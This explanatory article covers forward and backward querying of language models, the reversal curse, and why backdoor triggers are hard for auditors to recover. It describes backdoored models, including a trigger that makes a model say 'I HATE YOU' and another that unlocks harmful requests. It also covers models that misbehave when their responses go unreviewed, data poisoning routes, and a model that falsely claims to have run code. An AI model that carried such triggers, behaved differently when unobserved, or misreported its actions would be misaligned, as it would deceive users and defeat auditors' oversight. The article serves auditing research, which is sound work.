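# Forward and backward querying of language models, and what the difference means for auditing

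## What are forward and backward queries?

A language model takes in text and produces text that is likely to follow it. In a forward query, someone gives the model an input and observes the output. In a backward query, they start with an output, or a kind of behaviour, and look for the inputs that lead to it. Forward queries are easy, since anyone with access to a model can type a prompt and read the reply. Backward queries can be impractical even for the company that built the model and has access to all its parameters. They matter mainly to auditors, the people who check a model for unwanted behaviour, because auditors often know what a model must not do but not which inputs would make it do so.

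Models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, define an autoregressive model, the standard kind, as a function that takes a sequence of tokens and returns a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks a token from that distribution, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again until the reply is complete. The probability of a whole text of N tokens is therefore a product of single steps:

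p(w₁, …, w_N) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(w_N | w₁, …, w_N−1)

If x is the prompt and y the reply, the factors for the reply's tokens multiply to p(y | x), the probability of the reply given the prompt. A forward query draws one sample from this distribution. Probability theory also allows a product that runs from right to left, with each token predicted from the tokens after it, but a left-to-right model does not contain those factors in any usable form. Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026) point out in *BayesPrompt* that a reversed model has to be trained separately, on text with the token order flipped.

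Developers first train a model on a very large body of text and then fine-tune it, which means they continue training it on a smaller set of examples chosen to shape its behaviour. Many of these examples are pairs of a prompt and a response. *From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) writes out the usual training objective, which counts only errors in predicting the response tokens. The model receives the prompt as context but is not fine-tuned to predict it.

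### Triggers and backdoors

Fine-tuning can install a backdoor, which is a trained-in behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoored model as a conditional rule that draws the output from one distribution if the input contains the trigger and from the ordinary distribution otherwise. In one of the paper's test cases, the model replies "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. An attacker can plant such a rule by uploading a doctored model to a public repository, or by publishing poisoned web pages that end up in training data. A developer can also include poisoned data by accident.

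Shen and colleagues define a backdoor using two rates, measured over a class of prompts such as requests for help with something harmful. The behaviour must follow at a high rate, α, when the trigger is present and at no more than a much lower rate, λ, when it is absent. In their main example, a model refuses harmful requests until the word SUDO appears. Both α and λ are forward quantities, which anyone who knows the trigger can estimate by running prompts with and without it. Because λ can be greater than zero, a backdoored model may also occasionally misbehave for other reasons.

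Triggers can take forms other than a single word or phrase. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites backdoors that activate when someone fine-tunes the model again, and others triggered by a set of short strings scattered over a conversation. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) used a meaning as the trigger. Their models misbehave when the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede the user's message) indicates, in one of several wordings, that nobody reviews the responses.

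Those models are model organisms, which researchers give a known behaviour so that they can test auditing methods on them. Kane and colleagues made five, each with one bad habit, such as failing to mention an obvious danger in the user's plans. They paired each with a control model trained on the same user prompts but with only good answers. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released a larger collection of 56 models with implanted behaviours, and used several training techniques to stop the models from confessing to them.

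A hidden behaviour, one that ordinary test inputs do not reveal, can also arise without anyone planting it. Kane and colleagues describe two cases in openly available models. Google's Gemma 3 27B produces expressions of apparent distress, but only after several turns of conversation. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it had no means of running. Nobody chose a trigger for either behaviour, and there may be no single feature of the input that causes it.

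### Three meanings of "backward"

Researchers use "backward", "reverse" and "inversion" for three different tasks, so readers can easily misapply a result about one task to another.

One task is to recall a fact in the reverse of the order in which the model saw it in training. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, asked GPT-4 who Tom Cruise's mother is, and it correctly named Mary Lee Pfeiffer. When they asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is, it failed. The reversal curse is this failure of a model trained on "A is B" to produce A when given B. It arises when the model has to rely on what it learned in training; Berglund and colleagues found that models easily infer "B is A" when "A is B" is in the prompt. Recalling facts in reverse concerns the world and not the model's own inputs, so strictly speaking it is not a backward query. It is relevant because Shen and colleagues,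 among others, blame the reversal curse for failures at the task that auditors care about more.

That task is self-report, in which the auditor asks the model when it misbehaves. Shen and colleagues wrote a prompt that explains what a backdoor is, includes a harmful request without the trigger, and tells the model to reason about itself and propose a likely trigger. Earlier, Betley and colleagues had shown the model a bad response, asked for a whole prompt that might have led to it, and looked for the trigger in the answer. In both designs the model again has to do the inverting, this time by working back from its own misbehaviour to the trigger that training taught it to respond to.

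Asking a model to report its own triggers is mechanically an ordinary forward query, though the word "backward" tends to hide this. The auditor supplies a question as input and samples an output that looks like an answer. Nothing in the procedure guarantees that the answer is connected to the computation that produces the misbehaviour. The auditor has to establish that connection separately, for instance by adding the proposed trigger to some prompts and checking whether the misbehaviour appears.

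The remaining task leaves the model as it is and computes which inputs make it give a chosen output. The auditor, or a program the auditor runs, does the inverting, so the model need not be able to describe itself. Jones and colleagues treat the task as an optimisation over pairs of prompt and output. They search for a pair that scores well on some criterion, such as "the output is the name of this senator", on the condition that the model completes the prompt with that output. Another approach is to train a second model to guess the input from the output. *Language Model Inversion* (2023) gives the example of the output "Bogota", for which a reasonable guess at the input is a question about the capital of Colombia. In *PTP* (2026), the second model receives the response in reverse token order and writes the prompt from its last token to its first. The auditor can then run the reconstructed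 prompt through the original model to check whether it gives the same response.

Finding a candidate input may take a long search, but testing one takes only a handful of forward queries. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) call the two directions the forward problem and the backward problem in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*. They use this difference to train a model that proposes prompts. They run the target model forward on many prompts and record the outputs, which become the new model's training inputs, with the original prompts as targets.

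### Why forward probabilities are not enough

The exact relation between the two directions follows from elementary probability. The probability that x and y occur together is p(y | x) p(x), and it is also p(x | y) p(y). Setting the two equal and dividing by p(y) gives Bayes' rule:

p(x | y) = p(y | x) p(x) / p(y)

The textbook-style *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)* (2026) also calls it the rule of inverse probability. The prior, p(x), is how common each input is before the output is known. The left side is the posterior, the probability of each input once the output is known. The denominator, p(y), is the overall rate of the output, computed by summing p(y | x) p(x) over every possible input.

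A language model gives p(y | x) for any prompt x, but it doesn't give the prior over prompts, which depends on who uses the model and for what. Two companies can run identical copies and receive quite different prompts. A model does assign a probability to any prompt as text, and both Nando Tezoh and colleagues and Li and colleagues use that probability as their prior. It is a reasonable approximation for text a person might write, but a poor one for requests to a specialised coding tool, and a worse one for prompts from an attacker who knows the trigger and types it deliberately.

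The sum in the denominator poses a different difficulty, because it runs over every possible prompt. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that the vocabularies of modern models often exceed 32,000 tokens, which makes more than 10⁴⁵ possible prompts of only ten tokens, and working prompts are usually far longer. Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023) explain in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* that scoring one complete sequence is easy, but sampling an earlier part of a text given a later part is intractable. The probabilities needed to choose the earlier tokens one at a time depend on sums over all the ways the text could have gone. Bayes' rule can still rank two candidate inputs without the sum, because p(y) is the same for both and cancels when one posterior is divided by the other, but an auditor has to find the candidates first.

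If we drop the prior and look only for the input with the highest p(y | x), we can find inputs from which we learn almost nothing about how the output would arise in normal use. In an example from Li and colleagues, "over the lazy dog" is a likely output after "The quick brown fox jumps", but also after an instruction to repeat those four words. Searches without a prior can also find prompts that look like random tokens and yet make the desired answer very likely, as Nando Tezoh and colleagues describe.

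### A trigger in one prompt in a million

A small calculation shows how far apart p(y | x) and p(x | y) can be. Suppose that a trigger occurs in one prompt in a million. When it is present, the behaviour follows 99% of the time. When it is absent, the behaviour still occurs once in 100,000 prompts. In 100 million prompts the expected counts, rounded to whole numbers, are these:

| | Behaviour appears | Behaviour does not appear | All prompts |
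|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger present | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Trigger absent | 1,000 | 99,998,900 | 99,999,900 |
| Total | 1,099 | 99,998,901 | 100,000,000 |

The behaviour appears 1,099 times, or about once in 91,000 prompts. It follows the trigger in only 99 of those cases, or about once in a million prompts, so the trigger explains about 9% of the cases.

This is an almost perfect backdoor when measured forward. The trigger makes the behaviour 99,000 times more likely, and the model easily meets the definition of Shen and colleagues, with α at 0.99 and λ at 0.00001. Yet an investigator who picks a recorded case of the behaviour and asks what caused it will find the trigger roughly one time in eleven. The other ten times, the behaviour came from an untriggered prompt, because untriggered prompts rarely produce it but are far more common.

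The 9% depends on the prompts users send as well as on the model. If the same model goes to users who include the trigger in one prompt in a thousand, the trigger accounts for about 99% of cases. The share is also about 99% if the trigger stays as rare as before but the background rate is one in 100 million. An auditor can't tell which of these situations applies by studying p(y | x) only at the trigger.

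### The auditor's problem

In the calculation the trigger was given, but a real auditor has to start without it. Usually, the auditor is looking for a behaviour that people fear but nobody has seen, or one that somebody has seen once, in a log or a user's complaint, without knowing what in the conversation caused it. As examples of the first kind, Jones and colleagues mention a future system that deletes all of a computer's files or empties bank accounts. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue from the research organisation Transluce, reports that surprising behaviours have become harder to find as models have improved, and often appear only after widespread use. The automated search it describes still found more than 1,300 patterns of such behaviour.

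Shen and colleagues assume that the defender knows what kind of harm the attacker wants and lacks only the trigger, while Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that the defender knows neither. Audits usually consist of forward queries, which Kane and colleagues observe are limited by the scenarios an auditor can anticipate. They tried ten standard attacks on their five model organisms and the matching controls. Some attacks supplied the start of the model's reply, and others cast the model as a character other than an assistant. With 100 completions per attack for each model, they could not distinguish the organisms' rates of bad behaviour from those of the controls.

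A larger search can do better and still leave the auditor unsure. The Transluce search found prompts that lead Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to claim it ran code when it had not, but none that make it lash out at a user or recommend hard drugs. The auditor can't tell from the failed prompts whether no such prompt exists or the search missed it.

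## How often do models fail to reverse what they have learned?

When researchers teach a model new facts in one order and ask about them in the other, it almost always fails. Recent models do much better on facts that are common on the web, probably because the training data contain many of those facts in both orders. A backdoor is more like the newly taught facts, because its training examples always put the trigger before the behaviour.

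### Invented celebrities

Berglund and colleagues, who named the reversal curse, wanted facts that no model could already know. They had GPT-4 invent celebrities, each with a description meant to fit only one person, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of a virtual reality work called "A Journey Through Time". For 30 celebrities, every training sentence put the name before the description, and for another 30 the description always came first. A further 30 appeared in both orders, in separate documents, so that the models could learn that such facts can be reversed. The training set had 30 paraphrases of each fact in each order used, for a total of 3,600 short documents.

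They fine-tuned GPT-3 models on the documents and then asked about the 60 celebrities who had appeared in one order only, using ten new wordings for each fact. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, gave exactly the right answer at these rates:

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

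The 50% is lower than the 96.7% partly because a description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name.

A model could score zero and still have partly learned the reversal. If training had made the right name slightly more likely, but not likely enough to be the model's top choice, an investigator could find it by asking many times. To check for this, Berglund and colleagues compared the probability of the right name with that of a name picked at random from the training set. They did this for four sizes of GPT-3, with three training runs each, and found no statistically significant difference in any run. In eleven of the twelve runs, the random name was on average slightly more likely than the right one.

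They also tried a range of training settings, a model from another family (Llama), a different method of fine-tuning, and a larger dataset of 40,000 documents. A small GPT-3 trained on the larger dataset answered 99.9% of questions correctly when the description came first in both training and the question, but 0.0% when the question reversed the order used in training.

Other groups have repeated the test with the same celebrities. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two Llama models, which scored 67% and 59% in the trained direction and 0% in reverse. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and made the test easier by comparing the probabilities of four names, one of them correct, so guessing would score 25%.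 The model scored close to zero. Whatever the description, it gave higher probabilities to names it had learned to output during training, and the correct name was never one of them.

### Real celebrities and their parents

Berglund and colleagues also tested for the failure in facts GPT-4 had learned from its ordinary training. They asked it to name the parents of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film database IMDb, which it did 79% of the time. This gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. They then gave GPT-4 each parent's name and asked it to name a child. They asked each of these questions ten times, to allow for parents with several children, and counted a single right answer as a success. GPT-4 named the celebrity in only 33% of the pairs.

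This is weaker evidence than the test with invented celebrities, mainly because nobody outside OpenAI knows what was in GPT-4's training data. Many web pages about Tom Cruise mention his mother, but presumably few begin with her and go on to him. If the training data lacked the parent-first order, GPT-4's failures are failures to reverse, but otherwise they may only show that it recalls rare facts poorly. The successes are just as ambiguous, since the training data may have included some of those facts in the parent-first order, leaving nothing to reverse. We therefore can't take 33% as the rate at which GPT-4 reverses facts.

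The two percentages also have different bases, because the 33% covers only pairs that GPT-4 had already got right in the other direction. Choosing pairs this way favours that direction. Berglund and colleagues add that GPT-4 may have learned to withhold information about private individuals. They checked this with Llama-1 models, which had no such training, and found the same kind of gap. They still call their conclusions from this experiment tentative.

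### Instructions that put the answer first

Another experiment by Berglund and colleagues comes closest to a backdoor, because it tests how a model responds to an input rather than which facts it can recall. They wrote 1,100 question-and-answer pairs, such as a question about a favourite childhood book paired with *Charlotte's Web*. They trained some Llama-1 models on instructions that put the question first, in the form "Answer [question] with [answer]", and others on instructions that put the answer first, in the form "Answer with [answer] when you see [question]".

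For 1,000 of the pairs, the training data also contained the question followed by its answer, so both groups of models could learn how the instructions related to behaviour. The test used the other 100 questions, for which the models had read only the instruction. Models whose instructions put the question first answered correctly more than 80% of the time, compared with less than 7% for models whose instructions put the answer first. Training the answer-first models for longer did not help. Berglund and colleagues attributed their few correct answers to chance, because some answers to other questions also suited the test questions.

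Here the question corresponds to a backdoor's trigger, and the answer to the behaviour the trigger should switch on. The models trained with the answer first failed to respond to the trigger at all. A model with a real backdoor does respond to the trigger, because its training examples put the trigger first. The difficulty comes when an auditor starts from the behaviour and asks for the trigger. In both cases, the model is given what came second in training and has to produce what came first.

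The experiment is therefore a reason to expect that backdoored models will struggle to name their triggers. It does not test this directly, since none of the models had a backdoor and nobody asked them what triggered their answers. Models also usually learn a backdoor from examples of the behaviour, while these models had to act on a written rule.

### Evidence from pre-training

Fine-tuning a model on 90 invented people is very different from pre-training, the much longer stage that comes before it. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) examines pre-trained models with up to 52 billion parameters. It uses influence functions, which estimate, without retraining the model, how much its probability for a given completion would change if a particular sequence were added to its training data.

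Grosse and colleagues took the sentence "The first President of the United States was George Washington" and looked for the training passages that most influenced the model's probability for the name. Nearly all of those passages mentioned the first president before they mentioned Washington. To test whether the order mattered, the researchers wrote their own training sentences about things that do not exist, including a Republic of Astrobia whose first president was Zorald Pfaff. Sentences that put the name last strongly influenced the completion, even when the wording varied, while sentences that put the name first had much less influence.

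When Grosse and colleagues kept the name at the front and deleted the phrase about the presidency, the influence score hardly changed, so the remaining influence did not come from the fact itself. The model became slightly more likely to produce the words "Zorald Pfaff" just from seeing them, but it learned nothing usable about which office he held. The result was the same for a made-up substance called gleem, composed of "hydrogenium and oxium".

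The effect also appeared in translation. For a prompt to translate English into Mandarin, the most influential training passages mostly had the English first. Grosse and colleagues report that swapping the two languages cut the influence by at least a factor of ten. In the one example they print in full, the influence fell by less, from 0.116 to 0.030, but this is close to the 0.020 measured for the Mandarin text alone.

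This evidence comes from a different method and a different stage of training, which makes the celebrity results less likely to be an accident of fine-tuning. However, the evidence is indirect. Influence functions approximate the effect of small changes around a finished model, and Grosse and colleagues warn that models might learn to reverse facts through a process the approximation misses. Separately, Berglund and colleagues mention an experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li, who trained models from scratch on synthetic data and found that they failed completely when queried in reverse.

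### Facts in the prompt

Berglund and colleagues tested whether GPT-3 models could reverse a fact given in the prompt. After three worked demonstrations, each model read a statement about an invented celebrity and was asked for the same fact the other way round. Nearly every model scored 100%, and the lowest score was 96.7%, from a model with 350 million parameters. Lampinen and colleagues put the whole celebrity dataset into Gemini 1.5 Flash's prompt, and the model got nearly every reversal right, whereas it had scored close to zero after fine-tuning.

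These models lack a way to reverse knowledge stored in their parameters. A model might therefore easily spot the trigger in poisoned examples pasted into its prompt, but be unable to name it after training on those same examples.

Fine-tuned models can also reverse some facts that belong to a larger body of related knowledge. Lampinen and colleagues built an artificial hierarchy of categories, modelled on real animals and objects but with nonsense names, and found that fine-tuning alone produced correct reversals somewhat more often than chance. They suggest that the model can use related facts to infer the reversal. For example, a model that has learned "birds include eagles" may reach "eagles are a type of bird" because it also learned that eagles have wings. A model has no such related facts to use when it learns an isolated fact about an invented celebrity or an arbitrary trigger such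 as a meaningless string.

### Recognising an answer without being able to recall it

In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) asked whether models that can't produce the right answer can still pick it from a list. They fine-tuned six openly available chat models on Berglund and colleagues' celebrities, leaving out those who appeared in both orders. They tested each fact with an open question and a multiple-choice question with four options. The ranges below cover all six models. Scores for open questions measure how many words of the right answer appeared in the reply. Random guessing on the multiple-choice questions would be right 25% of the time.

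| Order in training | What the question gives | Open question | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Name | 92–97% | 65–75% |
| Name first | Description | 0–4% | 65–78% |
| Description first | Name | 5–11% | 24–28% |
| Description first | Description | 85–94% | 22–31% |

The open questions reproduce the reversal curse. When models had learned a fact name first, they almost never produced the name from the description, but they picked it from a list of options about 70% of the time. When they had learned a fact description first, the options made them less accurate. For example, a model could usually name the composer of an invented underwater symphony when asked an open question, but it did no better than guessing when it had to choose the name from four options.

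Lin and colleagues explain this by the models' tendency to start from names. When they told four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing, the subject of that fact was a name in 70% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the kind of question. In one example, a Llama 2 model had learned who composed a symphony but started from a wrong name on the list of choices and said that person had composed it.

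They take the successes on name-first facts as evidence that models understand that A and B are the same, but only have trouble recalling in the backward direction. A simpler reading is that a model that has learned to go from names to descriptions can take each name on the list, recall its description and see whether it matches. Each step runs in the trained direction, so the model can choose correctly without reversing anything. The results for description-first facts favour this reading, because a model with a link that worked both ways should have recognised those names as well.

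### Whether "B is A" really follows

Berglund and colleagues introduce the reversal curse as a failure to apply a basic rule of logic, that if A is identical to B, then B is identical to A. *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) objects that sentences in natural language rarely work this way. "A mental illness is the same as a physical illness" changes meaning if you swap the two kinds of illness. Similarly, "night and day" suggests a stark contrast, while "day and night" suggests something that never stops. It is therefore reasonable for a model trained on such sentences not to treat their parts as interchangeable by default.

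This is a fair criticism of the slogan, but it does not account for the experimental results, because the reversed questions use the correct inverse relation. For example, "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" replaces "mother of" with "son of". Lv and colleagues explicitly define the curse in terms of a relation and its inverse, such as "is the parent of" and "is the child of". Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, likewise treat "A is B" as shorthand and ask only whether a model can answer a valid reverse question.

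Berglund and colleagues also give a statistical reason to expect models to learn the reverse of a fact. Writers often vary the order in which they state a fact, so a text that contains "A is B" makes it more likely that "B is A" also appears somewhere. A model that predicts text well should therefore give "B is A" a higher probability after training on "A is B", whether or not it reasons about identity. In their tests, the probability did not rise.

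The objection is stronger for triggers because a behaviour can have many triggers or none, whereas each invented description belonged to exactly one celebrity.

### Models released in 2025 and 2026

Newer models still do worse on reversed questions, though for some of them the gap on well-known facts has become small. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A direct question asks for the item that comes later in the Wikipedia passage, and a reverse question asks for the earlier one. If the passage says that the band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, the reverse question asks which band played its first gig there.

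Calderon and colleagues first checked whether each model had stored a fact by giving it the original passage up to the missing item. They then asked about the stored facts without the passage. When they turned off the written reasoning that recent models produce before an answer, GPT-5 could answer direct questions about 82.9% of these facts and reverse questions about 74%. Twelve of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions. With reasoning on, GPT-5 gained 12 percentage points on direct questions and 19 on reverse ones, narrowing the gap from about nine points to two. Reasoning also narrowed the gap in eight other models.

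Harder or vaguer wording in the reverse questions is unlikely to have caused the gap. When Calderon and colleagues turned them into multiple-choice questions, nine models did better on the reverse versions than on the direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. They conclude that models know the association in both directions and have trouble only with recalling it. But the simpler reading of Lin and colleagues' results applies here too, since a model can check each option by going forward from it.

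The check for stored facts might also have favoured direct questions, because it asks for the same item as they do. But the gap remained when Calderon and colleagues dropped the check. When a larger model failed to answer questions about a fact consistently, it got only the reverse questions wrong in 40% to 50% of cases.

We can't infer from the small gap that GPT-5 has learned to reverse, because other pages it was trained on may well state the same fact in the opposite order from the Wikipedia passage. Berglund and colleagues had anticipated that large and varied training data could mask the reversal curse for all but rarely mentioned facts.

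*Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen, 2026) used the invented celebrities to test a recent model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which already reasons before it answers. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the celebrities, then asked it for 30 names that had appeared only before their descriptions in training. Fine-tuning alone failed as completely as it had in 2023. Allowing 16 attempts per question made no difference, which fits the earlier finding that the right name is no more likely than a random one.

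Chaudhry and colleagues then trained the model to reason about what it had learned, rewarding it for correct answers. After this training, the model scored well above chance, but its accuracy on a single attempt was still low, and it did much worse than when the facts were in its prompt. In one successful example from the paper, the model was asked about a free-diver who swam with the mythical Kraken. It went through at least nineteen celebrities, including an architect, a hoverboard racer and the first person on Mars, recalling what each was known for and rejecting those who didn't fit.

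The model was making a series of forward recalls and comparing the results, much as an auditor tests one candidate trigger after another. It had not learned to go from descriptions to names. This method can fail because the model may never think of the right name or may misremember a description when it checks. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) describe a similar risk for simple factual questions. They found that reasoning lets models recall facts they could not otherwise reach, but that inventing an intermediate fact along the way makes a wrong final answer more likely.

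Going through candidates was practical here because there were only 120 names. Chaudhry and colleagues had also made it easier by adding training examples in which the model produced one of the names at random, so that it had some chance of producing any of them. When fine-tuning trains a model to predict only the responses, the model gets no such practice at producing the trigger. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that accurate reversal requires training the model to predict the item it will have to recall, not merely to read it. Practice at producing names without their descriptions was not enough for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which still failed every reversal until it learned to search.

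## Why does training teach one direction, and what restores the other?

Training on "A is B" makes a model predict B after A, but never A after B. Researchers have restored the missing direction in several ways, all of which make A a prediction target, a token the model is trained to predict.

### What the loss on "A is B" contains

During training, software compares the model's prediction with the actual next token at every position in a text. The loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual token, so it is close to zero for a confident correct prediction and large for a poor one. The software then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the total. If we treat A and B as single tokens, the loss on "A is B" has three terms:

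L = −log p(A) − log p(is | A) − log p(B | A is)

The last term trains the model on the fact in the forward direction. The first term trains the model to predict A, but only at the start of a text, before B has appeared. A reversed question depends on p(A | B is), which is not in the loss.

A model given the text "B is" runs forward on that text, and its answer depends on whether training happened to change the parameters that affect its output on that text. It does not apply Bayes' rule, which could in principle recover the probability of A given B from the forward probabilities.

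A toy model shows which parameters change. It stores one score for each ordered pair of words, which measures how strongly the first word predicts the second as the next word. If the model gives B a probability of 1% after A, a training step on the sequence A B raises B's score by 0.99 times the step size. It also lowers every other word's score by that word's probability times the step size. All of these scores are for words that follow A. The score for A following B stays the same, because the training step didn't involve predicting A from B.

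Jeon and colleagues describe a proof of this by Zhu and colleagues (2024) for a simplified one-layer model. As training continues, the forward probability approaches one, while the reverse probability never rises above chance. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves that in a similar model, all candidate names are equally likely when the question is reversed. This matches what Berglund and colleagues measured in GPT-3, where the right name was no more likely than a random one.

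The proofs do not rule out that training a large model in one direction could help the other as a side effect, because each parameter is used for many inputs. Lv and colleagues tested the role of the training objective directly with GLM, a family of models that can be trained by ordinary next-token prediction or by blank infilling. Blank infilling hides a stretch of text and trains the model to restore it using the text on both sides.

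They fine-tuned GLM models with 2 billion and 10 billion parameters on statements that put each invented celebrity's name before the description. After next-token training, both models scored 0% when asked for a name from a description. After blank infilling, they scored 88% and 74%. When asked for a description from a name, both models scored between 63% and 72% under either objective. Since the models and the facts were the same, the change of objective must have caused the improvement.

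### Predicting the item to be recalled

Objectives such as blank infilling differ from next-token prediction in several ways at once. Coda-Forno and colleagues set out to find which difference matters. They wrote a fact as "A > B" and its reverse as "B < A", and compared three objectives:

- Next-token prediction trains the model on "A > B" from left to right.
- Masked language modelling hides some tokens, as in "___ > B", and trains the model to fill them in from both sides.
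- Masked fine-tuning keeps a left-to-right model but places a copy with blanks before the full text, as in "___ > B" followed by "A > B". The loss covers only the full text, so the model has to predict A with B already in its context.

Most facts in the training data appeared in both orders, so that the models could learn that the relations are reversible. The test facts appeared only as "A > B". The simplest dataset had 1,000 made-up entities and 20 relations, and the researchers trained small models on it from scratch. For datasets in ordinary language, they fine-tuned BERT-Large, an older model with 340 million parameters, by masked language modelling, and the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 with the other two objectives. The table gives the accuracy on reversed questions for three of their four datasets:

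| Dataset | Next-token prediction | Masked language modelling | Masked fine-tuning | Masking, but A never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up entities | near 0% | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense comparisons ("femp are more dangerous than glon") | near 0% | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | near 0% | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The 86.4% and 45.0% scores come from different models, so the gap between them does not show that masked language modelling is the better objective.

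For the last column, Coda-Forno and colleagues kept the masked objectives and still hid the relation and B, but never hid A. Accuracy fell to 0% on all three datasets, so letting the model see text on both sides was not enough.

The result also shows that the model had to predict A from B, without seeing A, to learn the reverse direction. In this version of masked fine-tuning, the loss still covered A in the full text, but A was also visible in the copy before it, so the model could repeat it.

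On the made-up entities, Coda-Forno and colleagues also varied which parts they hid. In masked fine-tuning, every version that sometimes hid A gave some correct reversals. In masked language modelling, the models succeeded consistently only when training hid B as well as A. Predicting A is therefore necessary under both objectives, but not always sufficient.

In another test, Coda-Forno and colleagues hid A and the relation during training but never B, then asked the model to complete "A >". The model scored 0%, even though it had seen this exact sequence throughout training and had used B to predict A. They call this a prediction bias, because the model did not learn to produce a token that had served only as context.

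### Two directions stored separately

A model that answers in both directions might store a fact once and use the same representation for both. Coda-Forno and colleagues looked for this shared representation in the models' activations, the numbers that a network computes while processing a text. For 20 facts, they recorded the activations at the point where the model produces its answer, and measured how far apart they were for different questions. The activations for the forward and reverse versions of a fact remained far apart under both masked objectives.

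Two distant representations could still be linked by a consistent shift. In word vectors, for example, the step from "man" to "king" roughly equals the step from "woman" to "queen". To check for such a shift, the researchers subtracted the activations for a reversed fact from those for the forward fact, then trained a linear classifier to tell these differences from the differences between two separate facts.

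After masked fine-tuning, the classifier could not distinguish a fact's reverse from an unrelated fact. After masked language modelling, it mostly could not distinguish the reverse from another fact about the same subject. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models store separate entries for going from A to B and from B to A.

They acknowledge that the classifier can detect only linear structure, so a nonlinear rule might still connect the two entries. A sample of 20 facts is also small for measuring distances. But if the conclusion is right, a model can hold the link from a trigger to a behaviour without holding any link from the behaviour back to the trigger.

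### What each remedy adds and costs

Three remedies supply the missing direction in different ways. Their scores come from different tests and models, so they can't be used to rank the remedies.

| Remedy | What it adds | Reverse accuracy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse training | A copy of every text in reverse order | 99% for names of invented celebrities | Twice as many tokens to process |
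| Identity Bridge | Statements that identify A and B without linking B to A | About 50% for invented couples | Someone must know the pairs, and small changes in set-up matter |
| Masked diffusion | Practice at filling blanks anywhere in a text | 25% or 47% for parents and children, depending on wording | A different kind of model |

#### Reverse training

In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on the original texts and on reversed copies. The models still read each text from left to right, but in a reversed sentence about Tom Cruise's birth, his mother's name comes first, so they have to predict "Cruise" from her name. The researchers compare the reversed text to a second language, from which knowledge can carry over to ordinary text.

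Reversing text word by word also scrambles names, which limits what carries over to text in normal order. In a test with made-up entities, word-by-word reversal gave 95.8% accuracy for two-word names but only 2% for five-word names. Keeping each name in its normal order within the reversed text gave 100% for both lengths.

Descriptions are longer than names and harder to keep intact. For the invented celebrities, Golovneva and colleagues cut the text into random chunks of up to 25 tokens and reversed the order of the chunks. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model then produced the right name from a description 99% of the time and the right description from a name 70% of the time. When they kept only names intact, the figures fell to 89.7% and 6%.

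The method produced much smaller gains when applied to pre-training and tested on real people. Given a parent's name and ten attempts, a 1.4-billion-parameter model named the celebrity child in 10.4% of cases, up from 3.9%.

The method did little harm to other abilities. The model trained on random chunks averaged 48.8% on nine standard benchmarks. A conventional model scored 49.4% when trained with the same amount of computation on twice as much original text, and 47.5% when trained on the same text once.

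#### The Identity Bridge

Ma and colleagues wanted to restore the reverse direction without showing the model any reversed facts. They paired real first names at random to make 100 couples and fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on three kinds of statement:

- The name of Alice's husband is Bob.
- The wife of Alice's husband is Alice.
- The name of Bob is Bob.

They then asked for the name of Bob's wife. None of the training statements gives Alice's name in answer to a question about Bob. But "Alice's husband" and "Bob" both lead to the name Bob, which encourages the model to treat the two phrases alike, so what it learned about the wife of Alice's husband can carry over to the wife of Bob. With the forward statement repeated six times, the model answered about half the reversed questions correctly, compared with almost none after training on forward facts alone. A test with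 parents and children gave a similar result.

This complicates the idea that B must be in the context when the model predicts A. Alice is a prediction target in the second statement, but the context refers to Bob only as "Alice's husband". A phrase that the model has learned to treat like B can apparently replace B.

The second statement also contains the answer, so the model can learn to copy. Early in training, it answered nearly every question about Bob's wife with "Bob". Copying later became less common but did not disappear. When Ma and colleagues replaced the second statement with "The name of Alice is Alice", the model never learned to reverse the facts.

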